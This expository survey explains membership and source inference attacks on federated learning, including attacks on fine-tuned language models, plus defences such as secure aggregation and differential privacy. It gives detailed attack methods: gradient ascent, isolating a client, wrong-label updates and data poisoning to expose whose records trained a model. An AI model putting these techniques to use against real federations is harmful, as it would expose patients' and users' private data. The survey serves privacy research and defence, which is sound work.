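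The results on diffusion models are weak, with AUCs of 0.59 and 0.62, roughly what the √(*d*/*n*) formula would predict for uploads as short as those embeddings. Still, the attack finds 4.5% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, 45 times as many as guessing would find, so a few pictures are exposed.

The attack also grew stronger as Zhu and colleagues raised the number of clients from 5 to 30. More clients dilute each record's effect on the global model, but they also give a server that sees the separate uploads more updates to compare. Part of the rise may come from clients holding fewer pictures, since CIFAR-100 has 50,000 training pictures and thirty clients with separate data can hold at most 1,667 each. But the attack did not weaken when Zhu and colleagues gave each client more pictures.

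### Two kinds of non-member

A record that is missing from hospital A's data may be in hospital B's data or in no client's data. The global model has trained on both hospitals' records, but the update A uploads mainly reflects A's own records.

A published success rate therefore depends on which non-members the researchers chose. About four in five of Zhu and colleagues' non-members came from other clients, so the 66.98% mostly measures how well FedMIA tells A's pictures from B's. Records that no client holds may be slightly harder to rule out. In the worked example, B's high cosine lowered A's score for B's record to 0.37, whereas a record that no client holds would score 0.5 on average.

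The server can run the test on every client in turn. A high score for one client suggests that the record is in that client's data. Low scores for all of them suggest that no client holds the record or that no client's update carries a clear trace of it. If the clients are cancer hospitals, a match with any of them is sensitive, but if they are general hospitals, it may matter more which one matched.

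### Which client held a known member

In source inference, the step after membership inference, the attacker already knows that a record was in the federation's data and tries to find out which client held it. Hu, Salcic and colleagues (2021), in *Source Inference Attacks in Federated Learning*, give the example of hospitals training a model for COVID-19 diagnosis, where linking a patient to a hospital in a badly hit region could expose the patient to discrimination.

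Their rule is to compute the record's loss on each client's uploaded model and name the client with the lowest. They derive it from Bayes' theorem, on the assumption that training is more likely to produce a model the lower its loss on the training data. Simplified a little, the probability that client *k* held the record is

$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{\bar\ell - \ell_k}{\gamma} + \log\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}\right), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

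Here *ℓ_k* is the loss on client *k*'s model, and *ℓ̄* is the expected loss for models trained without the record. The constant γ describes how random training is, and λ is the probability before looking at any model, which is 1/*K* for *K* equal clients. With ten hospitals, λ is 0.1. If A's model has a loss of 0.5 where 1.5 would be normal, and γ is 0.25, the probability rises to 0.86. If A's loss is the normal 1.5, it stays at 0.1. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) state in *Source Inference Attacks*, a longer version of the work, that the attack beats guessing when a client's model behaves differently on that client's data than other clients' models do.

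In the 2021 experiments, every client joined all 20 rounds, and the server tried to identify which client held each record, using 100 records from each client. With CIFAR-10 divided among five clients, it was right 55.2% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. With records of places people had visited divided between two clients, it was right 75.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. These figures are for the best of the 20 rounds, which a real server couldn't identify without knowing the answers, so they are somewhat too high. The models had also overfitted, with training accuracy above 97% and test accuracy around 70%.

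Hu and colleagues consider it impractical for a client to work out which other client holds a record, because a client sees only the averaged models and knows little about the other participants. That is true when every client joins every round. When some sit out, a client that saves the global models and knows who took part in each round can identify the holder from when the model's confidence on the record jumps.

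### Why unequal data helps the attacker

Researchers usually simulate unequal data by randomly splitting each class of images among the clients, with a parameter β controlling how uneven the split is. A large β gives every client a similar mixture of classes, while at β = 0.1 most of a client's images come from a few classes. The table shows the share of members that Zhu and colleagues identified with AlexNet on CIFAR-100 at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

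| Attack | Equal split | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine, one round | 7.26% | 7.98% | 5.99% |
| Loss series | 25.3% | 59.57% | 96.2% |
| Average cosine | 54.66% | 68.97% | 94.23% |
| FedMIA, cosine | 66.98% | 83.14% | 98.4% |

Hu and colleagues likewise found that source inference improved on all their datasets as the data was split less evenly among clients. A client with only a few kinds of record overfits to them, and the other clients' models handle those records badly, so the gap between its loss and theirs widens. When they raised the number of local training passes from two to six, the attack also improved on three of the six datasets and barely changed on the others.

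An attacker can reach the figures near 98% without detecting any individual record. Zhu and colleagues mention the extreme case of a client that holds a single class, where the label alone is a strong clue. Suppose that A is the only children's hospital in the federation. Its update will point towards any child's record, even that of a child it has never treated, and most of the non-members in the test are adults from other hospitals. A fair test of membership would draw the non-members from the same kinds of patient that A treats. The clue is legitimate for source inference, because if the server knows that a child's record was in the federation, the children's hospital is the likely source.

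### Secure aggregation

All these attacks need each client's separate update, which secure aggregation hides from the server. Clients add random masks to their updates, and the masks cancel in the sum. In the earlier example, the three clients uploaded 0.5, 1.5 and 1.0. To mask these values, A and B agree on a secret number, 8, which A adds and B subtracts. A and C agree on 3, which A adds and C subtracts, and B and C agree on 5, which B adds and C subtracts.

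- A sends 0.5 + 8 + 3 = 11.5
- B sends 1.5 − 8 + 5 = −1.5
- C sends 1.0 − 3 − 5 = −7.0

The server adds the masked numbers and gets 3.0, the correct total, but learns nothing else from them. Real protocols round the updates to whole numbers and let sums wrap around, like hours on a clock, so that a masked value is pure noise. They also have to handle clients that drop out before the masks cancel.

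Zhu and colleagues accept that secure aggregation blocks FedMIA but say that the extra computing and communication it requires hinder its use. At least one large federation has used it anyway. *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* (2022) describes pharmaceutical companies that trained a shared model under secure aggregation and judged the remaining risks acceptable when legal controls were added. The protocol also made it harder for them to measure how much each company had contributed.

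*Communication-Computation Efficient Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2020) reports an early test of masking, in which an attack used a single client's upload from CIFAR-10 training to label examples as members of the training set. About 70% of those labels were correct when the upload was unmasked, and 50% when it was masked. The 50% was guaranteed because a masked upload is random by design. The test therefore overstates the protection, which depends on how much the server can learn from the sum of the clients' uploads.

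### What the sum still reveals

The sum of the client updates gives the server the next global model, so every attack on global models still works. The drug-discovery federation conceded that a malicious company could learn that another participant had used a particular compound, but could not tell which company it was as long as every company took part in every round.

That last condition is easy to break. Suppose three clients each send a fixed number, and only two join each round. If A and B sum to 5, B and C to 7, and A and C to 6, then A sent 2, B sent 3 and C sent 4. Real updates change from round to round, so the solution is only approximate, but a server that knows which clients joined each round can collect hundreds of such equations. *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* (Kerkouche, Ács and Fritz, 2023) found that membership inference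 worked better when the attack separated out only the few features it used, rather than the whole update.

Ngo, Östman and colleagues (2024), in *Secure Aggregation is Not Private Against Membership Inference Attacks*, went further and attacked the sum from a single round. Their server has two candidate updates and must decide which of them a given client sent. It treats everybody else's updates as noise, which is close to normally distributed when there are many clients, and compares how probable the observed sum is under each candidate. The difficulty depends on Δ, the distance between the two candidates measured in standard deviations of the noise. For the two most different updates that a client could send,

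$$\Delta \geq 2\sqrt{d/n}$$

where *d* is again the number of parameters but *n* is now the number of other clients. Each parameter on its own is well hidden by the other clients. There are so many parameters, though, that the faint evidence adds up.

Their larger model classified handwritten digits and had only 7,850 parameters. With 89 other clients, Δ is at least 19. *Gaussian Differential Privacy* describes 0.5 on this scale as reasonable protection and 6 as almost none. Lowering the bound to 0.5 would take more than 125,000 clients in a round. Splitting the model into smaller pieces and summing each one separately doesn't help, because the evidence from the pieces adds up.

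The experiments used 60, 70 and 90 clients in the first round of training, when the server has seen the least. The server simulated 25,000 client updates to learn what the noise looked like. On a model that predicted income from census records, it could keep its false positive and false negative rates as low as 0.5% at the same time. It did better on the digits. Going from 60 to 90 clients made little difference, so the weakness is not confined to small federations.

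However, the experiment shows less about individual records than the paper's title suggests. The two candidate updates came from different sets of records, and the server chose the most distinguishable pair out of thousands. A single patient's record changes an update far less. Under the idealised assumption of random gradients, a record in a sum over ten clients with 5,000 records each lies 4.5 standard deviations from a non-member, for a model with a million parameters. With ninety clients the distance falls to 1.5 standard deviations, and real gradients would lower both figures. Ngo and colleagues show that secure aggregation does not guarantee privacy for a client's update in the worst case, but how well it hides one record depends on the number of clients and how much data they have.

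Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese (2021) showed in *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* that a malicious server can also get around secure aggregation, however many clients take part.

### Fine-tuning language models together

Federations that fine-tune language models usually freeze the original model and have clients train a small add-on, such as LoRA matrices or an adapter. An adapter is a pair of small layers inserted into the network. The first compresses its input and the second expands it again. *DP-FedLoRA* (2025) assumes a server that follows the protocol but runs membership inference on each client's LoRA matrices.

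Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Efficient Membership Inference Attacks against Federated Large Language Models*, found that the cosine works badly for these models. In BERT, an older language model, the vectors representing different sentences had pairwise cosines between 0.91 and 1. The gradients of different sentences are therefore strongly correlated, so the assumption of random directions fails. The model also starts out well trained and converges within an epoch or so, which leaves little training history to follow.

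Their own attack, ProjRes, uses the gradient of a linear layer. The layer receives one input vector per token, and its gradient contains one vector per output, each a weighted sum of the input vectors. So if a batch contains the input vectors (1,2,0) and (0,1,1), every gradient vector lies in the plane spanned by those two. The attacker runs a candidate text through the model up to that layer and measures how far the resulting vector is from the plane. For (1,2,0) the distance is zero. For a text with the vector (1,0,0), the nearest point in the plane is (0.33, 0.33, −0.33), so the distance, which is the sum of the absolute differences, is 1.33. Deng and colleagues recommend calling a text a member if its distance is below 0.01.

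In three dimensions, a non-member could easily fall in the plane by chance. But Llama3-8B, a language model from Meta, uses vectors with 4,096 dimensions. The vectors from sixteen texts of 20 tokens each span at most 320 dimensions, so another text's vector is very unlikely to lie exactly in that space.

The experiments used 30 clients that trained adapters on four datasets of short texts and reviews. Each client sent the gradient of one batch of 16 texts, and the server attacked in round 50. The table shows the range of AUCs across the datasets.

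| Model | FedMIA | ProjRes |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 0.61–0.75 | 0.81–1.00 |
| GPT2-Large | 0.55–0.72 | 0.82–1.00 |
| Llama3-8B | 0.49–0.55 | 0.73–1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.49–0.56 | 0.87–1.00 |

ProjRes was perfect on the two datasets of single sentences and weakest on long film reviews, which put more tokens into each batch. It needs no reference models or history, and for BERT it worked as well after one epoch as after 400. Jiang and Shen (2026) explain in *FISGuard* that the attack does not depend on memorization, because a text affects the gradient the first time a client uses it. Preventing overfitting would therefore not stop the attack. Ran and colleagues had reached an AUC of only 0.775 against a finished LoRA model, though they were looking for texts in a set of 8,000 rather than a batch of 16.

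Batch size is also the main limit on these results. On Qwen2.5-14B, with single sentences, ProjRes stayed perfect up to batches of 64. With batches of 1,024, its AUC fell to 0.96 for LoRA and 0.64 for the smaller adapter. A client in ordinary federated averaging takes many training steps over all its data before it uploads anything, and 5,000 texts of 20 tokens would supply 100,000 input vectors, far more than the layer has dimensions. The test would then have little information for telling members from non-members. FedMIA was built for clients that upload the result of a whole round of training, so its near-random scores on single-batch gradients don't show that it would fail against federated averaging of the same models.

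Deng and colleagues also tested only 100 members and 100 non-members in each setting. With the recommended cutoff, ProjRes misclassified no non-members on two of the datasets, and it identified every member on one and 84% on the other. But zero false positives in 100 non-members is compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 3%, so the experiment can't establish how the attack performs at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

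The researchers left out secure aggregation, which would show the server only the sum of the clients' updates and which they consider too much overhead for federated language models. It would probably help a large federation much more than a small one. Thirty clients with 16 texts of 20 tokens each would add 9,600 input vectors to the sum, more than Llama's 4,096 dimensions, so the server would lose most of the signal. Three clients would add only 960, and the server could still tell that some client had used a text, but not which one.

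## Attackers who alter the training

A passive attacker learns only what ordinary training reveals, which may be little late in a run because the model already fits its training records. Their gradients are small, and another round barely changes them. An active attacker alters a model that clients are about to train, so training on a particular record has a visible effect again.

Altering the model to expose its training data works only while training continues. Someone with the weights of a finished model can alter a copy, but no hospital will then train that copy on its patients, and the attacker needs that training to find out who the patients are. Nasr and colleagues therefore class attacks on finished models as passive. A server can alter the global model, send it out and read the clients' responses within one round. A malicious client needs longer, because its altered upload reaches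 the others in the next average, and their response reaches the attacker in the average after that. A client therefore gains nothing by altering its upload in the last round.

### Raising the loss on a record

Ordinary training lowers the loss by moving each parameter against the gradient. The attacker picks a record *x* and moves the parameters the other way:

$$w \leftarrow w + \gamma\, \nabla \ell(w; x)$$

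Here γ sets the size of the gradient ascent step, which makes the model perform badly on *x*. If a client holds *x*, its next round of local training sharply reduces the large loss on that record. If no client holds *x*, the loss falls only as much as training on similar records lowers it. The attacker then measures the loss on *x* in the next models it receives.

An invented example shows why the detour helps. A model gives the correct diagnosis a probability of 0.90 for each of two X-rays, and a hospital holds only one of them. The diagnosis is yes-or-no, and a training step raises the rescaled confidence log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) by 1 − *p*. The example ignores what the X-rays have in common.

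| | Before local training | Member after one step | Non-member after one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| No interference | 0.900 | 0.909 | 0.900 |
| After gradient ascent | 0.300 | 0.463 | 0.300 |

The gap between member and non-member grows from 0.009 to 0.163, because a training step corrects a bad prediction much more than a good one. A real non-member would also recover somewhat, since training on other X-rays improves the model's prediction for it.

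Repeating the gradient ascent in every round widens the gap between members and non-members. When Nasr and colleagues did this on the Purchase100 shopping records, the gradients of targeted members stayed about as small as those of untargeted members, because the clients' training kept reversing the ascent. The gradients of targeted non-members kept growing.

### Isolating one client

Averaging protects a client by mixing its model with the other clients' models. A malicious server can remove that protection by sending one client its own model back instead of the average. In the earlier example of ten equal clients, averaging cut the effect of one patient's file on a parameter from 0.02 to 0.002. If the server isolates a hospital this way, the hospital's model keeps the full effect of 0.02 and then trains on the same patient again. After many rounds, the model has memorized far more about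 the hospital's records than it would have with averaging.

Only the server can do this, because a client doesn't control what the other clients receive. The server can also combine it with gradient ascent.

### The first results

Nasr and colleagues tested both methods on the four-client federation they had used for their passive attacks. The figures are attack accuracies, and guessing would score 50%.

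| Data and model | Server, passive | Server, ascent | Server, isolation | Server, both | Client, passive | Client, ascent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, AlexNet | 85.1% | 88.2% | 89.0% | 92.1% | 73.1% | 76.3% |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 79.2% | 82.1% | 84.3% | 87.3% | 72.2% | 76.7% |
| Texas hospital records | 66.4% | 69.5% | 69.3% | 71.7% | 62.4% | 66.4% |
| Purchase100 | 72.4% | 75.4% | 75.3% | 82.5% | 65.8% | 69.8% |

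Gradient ascent alone added about 3 points for the server and 3 to 4.5 for a client. Using both methods added between 5 and 10 points for the server. This put the server ahead of the attack on finished models in every row, though the two attacks targeted different models. The margin was only 3.4 points on the hospital records.

The individual gains from ascent alone are hard to trust because Nasr and colleagues tested the ascent attacks on only 100 members and 100 non-members. A single test of that size has a standard error of two to three points. The passive tests used 8,000 or 10,000 records. The server's advantage is probably real, because its results were averaged over the participants, which reduces the noise, and they change in the same direction in every row. The client's gain on AlexNet is doubtful, because the other figure they report for the passive client on AlexNet, 76.7%, is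 higher than the figure for the active client. A sample of 100 non-members is also too small to measure how well the attacks work at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

In *Cronus*, Chang, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2019), including two of the three original researchers, ran the server's ascent attack on other four-party federations. Accuracy against a single party's updates rose from 77.1% to 84.9% on shopping records, from 64.8% to 67.3% on photographs of house numbers, and from 79.9% to 80.5% on CIFAR-10. They also tried a federation whose members exchange predictions on public data instead of parameters. There the active attack raised accuracy by less than a percentage point on two datasets and lowered it on the third. A server can't overwrite a client's parameters in that design, and its passive attacks were already weak, at 54.6% to 57.0%.

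### Wrong labels for one client

A malicious server in a large federation can't keep choosing the same client without arousing suspicion. Zheng and Li's *CMI* simulates 100 clients with 500 records each, from which the server picks 10 per round for 100 rounds. The chance that an honest random draw would pick one particular client every time is 10⁻¹⁰⁰, so the server chooses its victim in only 16 rounds, two standard deviations above the expected 10. The paper estimates that random selection would pick at least one of the 100 clients that often 87% of the time, so a client picked 16 times can't conclude that it was targeted.

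In those rounds the server isolates the client. From about a third of the way through, it also trains the model to give each target record the wrong label to which the model currently assigns the highest probability. The client's honest training restores the correct label for the records it holds and leaves most of the others wrong. Finally, the server compares the model's confidence scores with thresholds it learned from 256 reference models.

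The table gives the average accuracy over three runs, on 100 members and 100 non-members. The attack in the first column does not change the loss but apparently still isolates the client.

| Data | Isolation | With gradient ascent | With wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase100 | 91.8% | 92.8% | 97.3% |
| Texas hospital records | 82.8% | 87.7% | 90.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 73.8% | 78.0% | 90.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 96.5% | 97.3% | 98.3% |

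Gradient ascent again added one to five points. Using wrong labels added as many as 17, which Zheng and Li attribute to the effect accumulating over rounds. On Purchase100, the chosen wrong label stayed the same for over 95% of the targets through the last five attack rounds, so each round reinforced the one before. Gradient ascent doesn't push the model toward a fixed label, and it can make the loss explode.

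The first column is already very high, though. A network trained alone on 500 pictures can memorize nearly all of them, and the 96.5% accuracy on CIFAR-100 was reached without manipulating the loss. For clients with little data, isolation may account for most of the risk.

### Finding the client that held a record

The passive rule for source inference picks the client whose model has the lowest loss on the record. Gradient ascent should help here too, because only the client that holds the record lowers the loss again when it trains. In *Where Does This Data Come From?* (IJCAI 2025), Chen, Xu and colleagues tested this with ten clients over 20 rounds. Their server also makes altered copies of the record, such as rotated or cropped ones, raises the loss on those as well, and averages each client's loss over all of them.

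The table shows how often the server named the right client when the data were split very unevenly (β = 0.1). Guessing would be right 10% of the time.

| Attack | Synthetic data | Purchase100 | MNIST (handwritten digits) | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | 51.7% | 66.2% | 42.3% | 62.5% |
| Ascent only | 55.6% | 69.8% | 44.7% | 67.3% |
| Altered copies only | 61.4% | 72.6% | 60.1% | 72.5% |
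| Both | 65.7% | 78.3% | 63.7% | 74.3% |

Ascent alone added 2.4 to 4.8 points, while the altered copies added 6 to 18 points. A passive server could average over altered copies too, so much of the improvement doesn't seem to require altering the training. When every client had nearly the same mixture of data, the full attack on MNIST was right only 17.3% of the time. As in Hu and colleagues' passive experiments, the success rates come from the best round and are somewhat too high.

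### Malicious clients

The server averages a client's altered update with the others before the victims receive the result. *Find a Scapegoat* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2025) still reports large gains for clients that raise the loss. In the paper's own attack, the client uploads updates that teach the global model wrong labels for the target records. The last column gives the results of this attack when the server discards the updates whose direction differs most from the rest.

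| Data | Passive | Gradient ascent | Wrong labels | Wrong labels, with filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas hospital records | 64.3% | 82.6% | 89.7% | 80.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 58.0% | 72.7% | 91.3% | 71.3% |
| STL10 (photographs) | 61.7% | 80.7% | 90.0% | 82.7% |
| FER2013 (facial expressions) | 63.0% | 82.3% | 93.3% | 78.6% |

Ascent gained 15 to 19 points here, compared with the 3 to 4.5 points that Nasr and colleagues measured for a client. The passive attack in this comparison seems to be simple, which would exaggerate the difference, and these figures also come from the best round. The attacker in the table also sees the honest clients' updates, which an ordinary client would not. Without them, the wrong-label attack on the hospital records fell from 89.7% to 84.3%, which is still serious.

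With one malicious client in the federation, the attacks weakened as the number of clients rose from 8 to 30, because the attacker's share of the average shrank. A single phone in a federation of a thousand could presumably do very little.

### Damage, detection and contracts

An attacker who makes the model worse risks being noticed. In one federation that Chen, Xu and colleagues attacked, the finished model's accuracy fell from 91.65% to 88.51%. A gentler setting kept accuracy at 90.87% and identified the right client 61.4% of the time, down from 65.7%. Nobody would notice such a small loss of accuracy without a clean run for comparison. The damage is easier to see when the server tests many records against one client. Zheng and Li warn that the victim may notice that the model it receives is strangely inaccurate, and they advise clients to refuse to upload if the server selects them implausibly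 often. That advice would help because the attack works better with more rounds. Going from 16 to 25 rounds raised one version of their attack on CIFAR-10 from 86.0% to 93.2%.

A trusted server can check whether its clients have altered the model. In Kuehne-Schlinkert's *Quantization-Tolerant Gradient Auditing for Active Inference-Attack Detection in Federated Learning* (2026), the server draws a secret batch of 16 records each round. Every client must return a short fingerprint of the gradient that the batch produces on the model the client received. A client that altered its model returns the wrong fingerprint.

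Honest computers round numbers differently, so the check has to tolerate small disagreements. At most 3.2% of a fingerprint's blocks differed between honest machines, while an alteration changed at least 65%. The server raises an alarm above 5%. On CIFAR-10, the audit caught all 48 attackers that ran gradient ascent or a similar active attack, with no false alarms from the fingerprint, but it missed all 48 when the attackers had adapted to the audit. It also can't detect a passive client, and it assumes an honest server.

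Clients have fewer ways to check a server. They could detect isolation by comparing the models they received, because an honest server sends everyone the same one. That comparison would not expose a server that runs gradient ascent and sends the result to all of them.

Organisations that federate usually have contracts, and Kuehne-Schlinkert treats the server as trustworthy on that basis. This assumption is fair for a company's policy but less safe for an intruder or a rogue employee. Even they take a bigger risk by altering models than by reading them, because copying stored uploads may leave no trace outside the server, whereas an altered model ends up on the clients' disks. Passive attacks are therefore probably the more likely threat from a server in a federation of hospitals, although active attacks are stronger.

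Differential privacy is a defense that doesn't require detecting the attacker. Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro (2020) found in *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* that it reduces membership inference by attackers who can see the model's parameters. Zheng and Li had clients train with it by limiting each record's gradient and adding noise. The accuracy of their attack on CIFAR-10 fell from 86.0% to 54.5%, but the model's accuracy fell from 88.2% to 36.3%.

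The defence looked worse when the client held only half of the classes, since the attack was still right 75% of the time. An attacker would get the same score by calling a picture a member whenever the client holds its class, because that guess is right for all the members and half of the non-members. The remaining accuracy may therefore reveal only which classes the client holds, not anything about individual pictures.

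### Poisoning the data before training

In centralised training, outsiders have no model to alter between rounds, but they may be able to add records to the pooled data. *Truth Serum* (Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, 2022) describes an attacker who does this once, before training, and afterwards can only query the finished model. The attacker inserts several copies of the target record with the same wrong label. If the true record is also in the data, it pulls the model's prediction back towards the correct label.

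For one picture of a ship, models trained without poisoning gave the correct label 99.99% to 100% confidence when the picture was a member and 99.98% to 100% when it was not, so an attacker could not tell the cases apart. When the attacker added 16 mislabelled copies to the training data, confidence ranged from 0.4% to 28.5% for a member and from 0% to 2.4% for a non-member. Copies with the correct label would not help, because the model would then learn the picture in both cases.

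Tramèr and colleagues used LiRA to attack 250 randomly chosen pictures. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, adding eight poisoned copies of each picture to the training data raised the share of members found from 7% to 59% on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, poisoning raised it from 22% to 69%. They ran the attack against 128 models, which gives about 16,000 non-member trials, enough to measure a false-positive rate that low. This is better evidence than any of the federated studies above provides, since those report accuracy and mostly test 200 records at a time.

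Poisoning also puts people with ordinary records at risk. Among the 5% of pictures that were safest without poisoning, four poisoned copies raised the share of members found from 0.1% to 43%. The attack also needs much less computation. With 16 copies, an attacker who used a single confidence threshold and no reference models found 43% of members, while the same threshold without poisoning did no better than guessing.

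The attacker has to know the target record, or one much like it, before training starts. Poisoning all 250 targets at once lowered the model's accuracy on new pictures from 92% to 88%. An attacker who chose no targets but supplied half of the data, all mislabelled, raised the share of members found among everyone else's records from 9% to 16%.

Tramèr and colleagues point out that cryptography does not prevent these attacks. Two hospitals could train a model together on encrypted data, without seeing each other's patient records, and one could still choose its own records so as to expose the other's. Limiting how much any record can contribute to the loss weakened the targeted attack. They expect differential privacy to prevent it, because its guarantee holds for every dataset, including a poisoned one.

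## Differential privacy with and without the intermediate models

Differential privacy limits how well any membership test can work, whatever records the other clients hold. The limit depends on what the attacker observes. Most proofs assume that the attacker sees every intermediate model, as a client in a federation might. Theorists have found that developers who release only the finished model can promise outsiders stronger privacy in some cases but not in others.

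### A limit on every membership test

Take a dataset *D* and a second dataset *D′* that lacks one of its records. A training procedure *M* that involves chance is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *E* of possible observations,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in E] \leq e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(D') \in E] + \delta$$

and the same inequality holds with *D* and *D′* swapped. Let *E* contain all the observations that lead an attacker to answer "member". The probability on the left is then the true-positive rate and the one on the right is the false-positive rate, so TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, an attacker who wrongly accuses 0.1% of non-members finds at most about 0.27% of members.

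With ε = 10, the factor e^ε is about 22,000, so the inequality gives no useful bound at that false-positive rate. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to private synthetic data, calls this level "formally almost vacuous" but adds that it may still give substantial protection in practice.

One pair of ε and δ is a crude summary, and the Gaussian form of differential privacy is more informative. Its parameter μ is the ratio of gap to standard deviation from the example with three clients. Measured in standard deviations, the attacker's normally distributed evidence has a mean of 0 without the record and μ with it. An attacker who accuses whenever the number exceeds *t* has a false-positive rate of Φ(−*t*) and a true-positive rate of Φ(μ − *t*), where Φ is the share of a standard normal distribution below a value. Eliminating *t* gives

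$$\text{TPR} = \Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(\text{FPR}) + \mu\right)$$

Training satisfies the Gaussian guarantee with parameter μ if no test of any record's membership can beat this curve. A μ of 2 corresponds to an ε of about 10 at δ = 0.00001, yet the curve limits the attacker to identifying 14% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

### Clipping and noise

The standard way to get such a guarantee is DP-SGD, a noisy version of stochastic gradient descent. It changes ordinary training in two ways:

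1. It clips each record's gradient. A gradient longer than a chosen length *C* shrinks to length *C*, and a shorter one stays as it is.
2. It adds up the clipped gradients of the batch and adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ*C* to every parameter.

One record can change the sum by at most *C*, and the noise has standard deviation σ*C*, so a single step has μ = 1/σ. With σ = 5, μ is 0.2.

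The noise makes the model less accurate. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) cites results on CIFAR-10 in which private training reached only 60% accuracy with ε around 1, and needed ε around 8 to pass 80%. Ordinary training exceeds 99%. Developers therefore have a strong reason to hope that the official ε overstates the real leak.

### How the privacy loss adds up

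Suppose a federation takes one noisy step per round, a certain record contributes to every step, and an observer saves every global model. In the proofs, the observer also knows the starting point, the step size and all the other records.

The observer can subtract each global model from the next and recover that round's noisy sum. After also subtracting the other records' gradients, the observer has either pure noise or noise plus the target's gradient. In units of *C*, and along the direction of that gradient, each round contributes a signal of at most 1 and noise with a standard deviation of σ. Over *T* rounds the signal adds up to *T* and the noise only to σ√*T*. Their ratio is

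$$\mu_T = \frac{T}{\sigma\sqrt{T}} = \mu\sqrt{T}$$

This is the arithmetic of the independent snapshots in the earlier section, and here it applies exactly, because the training procedure draws fresh noise every round. With μ = 0.2 per round:

| Rounds | μ after all rounds | ε at δ = 0.00001 | Most members found at 0.1% FPR | At 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.2% | 1.7% |
| 25 | 1.0 | 4.4 | 1.8% | 9% |
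| 100 | 2.0 | 10 | 14% | 37% |
| 400 | 4.0 | 24 | 82% | 95% |

Theorists call this addition composition. It is tight, meaning that some attacker can reach the limit. *Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model* (Cebere, Bellet and Papernot) describes how earlier researchers showed this by inserting a gradient of the maximum length into the training and then looking for it in each intermediate model. An ordinary X-ray usually leaks less, because its gradient shrinks once the model has learned it, but the guarantee has to cover the record that leaks most.

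Someone who sees only the last model doesn't necessarily learn less. In the example, the last model is the starting point minus the step size times the total of the noisy sums from all rounds. If the other records' gradients don't depend on the model's parameters, the observer can subtract their total. The signal is again *T* and the noise σ√*T*, so μ is 2 after 100 rounds.

Hiding the earlier models helps when a record contributes to only some rounds. If σ = 0.5 and a client takes part in one of 100 rounds, an observer who has the models from before and after that round sees a signal of 1 under noise with standard deviation 0.5, so μ is 2. An observer who has only the last model sees the same signal under the combined noise of all 100 rounds, which has a standard deviation of 5, so μ is 0.2. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the largest share of members an attack can find falls from 14%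 to 0.2%.

This calculation assumes that later rounds only add noise. In a real model, one client's update also changes where the other clients start, and their training may shrink or enlarge the difference it makes. Most disagreement about hidden-state analysis is about which of these happens.

### Losses that shrink differences

For some simple models, later training provably shrinks the difference. A loss is convex if it never curves downwards, and strongly convex if its upward curvature never falls below some positive amount. It is smooth if its gradient can't change abruptly. *Mitigating Privacy-Utility Trade-off in Decentralized Federated Learning via f-Differential Privacy* (2025) restates the standard result that a small enough gradient step on a smooth convex loss never moves two models further apart. If the loss is also strongly convex, the step brings them closer by at least a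 fixed factor. The earlier federation with three clients and one parameter had a strongly convex loss, and its gap halved every round.

Suppose that a penalty on large parameters shrinks the model by a tenth in every round, while the record pushes it by the same amount each time. What the record did 20 rounds ago has shrunk to 12% of its original size, and so has the noise from that round. The last model mostly reflects the most recent rounds, and its μ can't exceed

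$$\frac{1}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{1+0.9}{1-0.9}} \approx 4.36 \times 0.2 = 0.87$$

even after a million rounds. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, this limits the attacker to 1.3% of members. Someone who saved every model can undo the known shrinking and still gets a μ of 2 after 100 rounds and 4 after 400.

Ye and Shokri (2022), in *Differentially Private Learning Needs Hidden State (Or Much Faster Convergence)*, proved a general result of this kind for training in small batches over many passes. Their bound on the last model levels off, whereas the composition bound keeps growing with every pass. They need four assumptions:

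- The loss is strongly convex.
- The loss is smooth.
- One record can change the gradient by only a limited amount.
- The step size stays below a threshold set by the loss's curvature.

Their bound is certain to be tighter than composition's after 1/(λη) + *n*/*b* passes, where λ is the minimum curvature, η the step size, *n* the number of records and *b* the batch size. In their numerical example, with 50 records in batches of two, that takes 75 passes. If a model finishes training sooner, using composition instead loosens the bound only a little. The benefit is also smaller for records in the last batch of a pass, because less noise is added after they are used.

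A group of hospitals could use the result for logistic regression, a simple model that could predict a complication from lab values. Ye and Shokri show how to meet the result's assumptions for this model by penalising large parameters, capping the size of each patient's input and clipping the gradients before adding the penalty's contribution. The proof doesn't cover image networks because their loss isn't convex.

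### The dispute over neural networks

The negative results for neural networks come from deliberately constructed worst cases. Cebere and colleagues let an auditor choose, before training, the gradient the target record would produce at each step. The auditor sees only the initial and final models.

When Cebere and colleagues inserted a gradient at every one of 250 steps, the leak from the last model matched the composition bound. They put the gradient's whole permitted length *C* into a single parameter. In a large network, the gradients of real records are spread over so many parameters that they barely disturb any one of them. A housing-price model had only 68 parameters, so they first simulated the training to find the parameter that moved least. They conclude that hiding the intermediate models gives no extra protection to a record that DP-SGD uses at every step.

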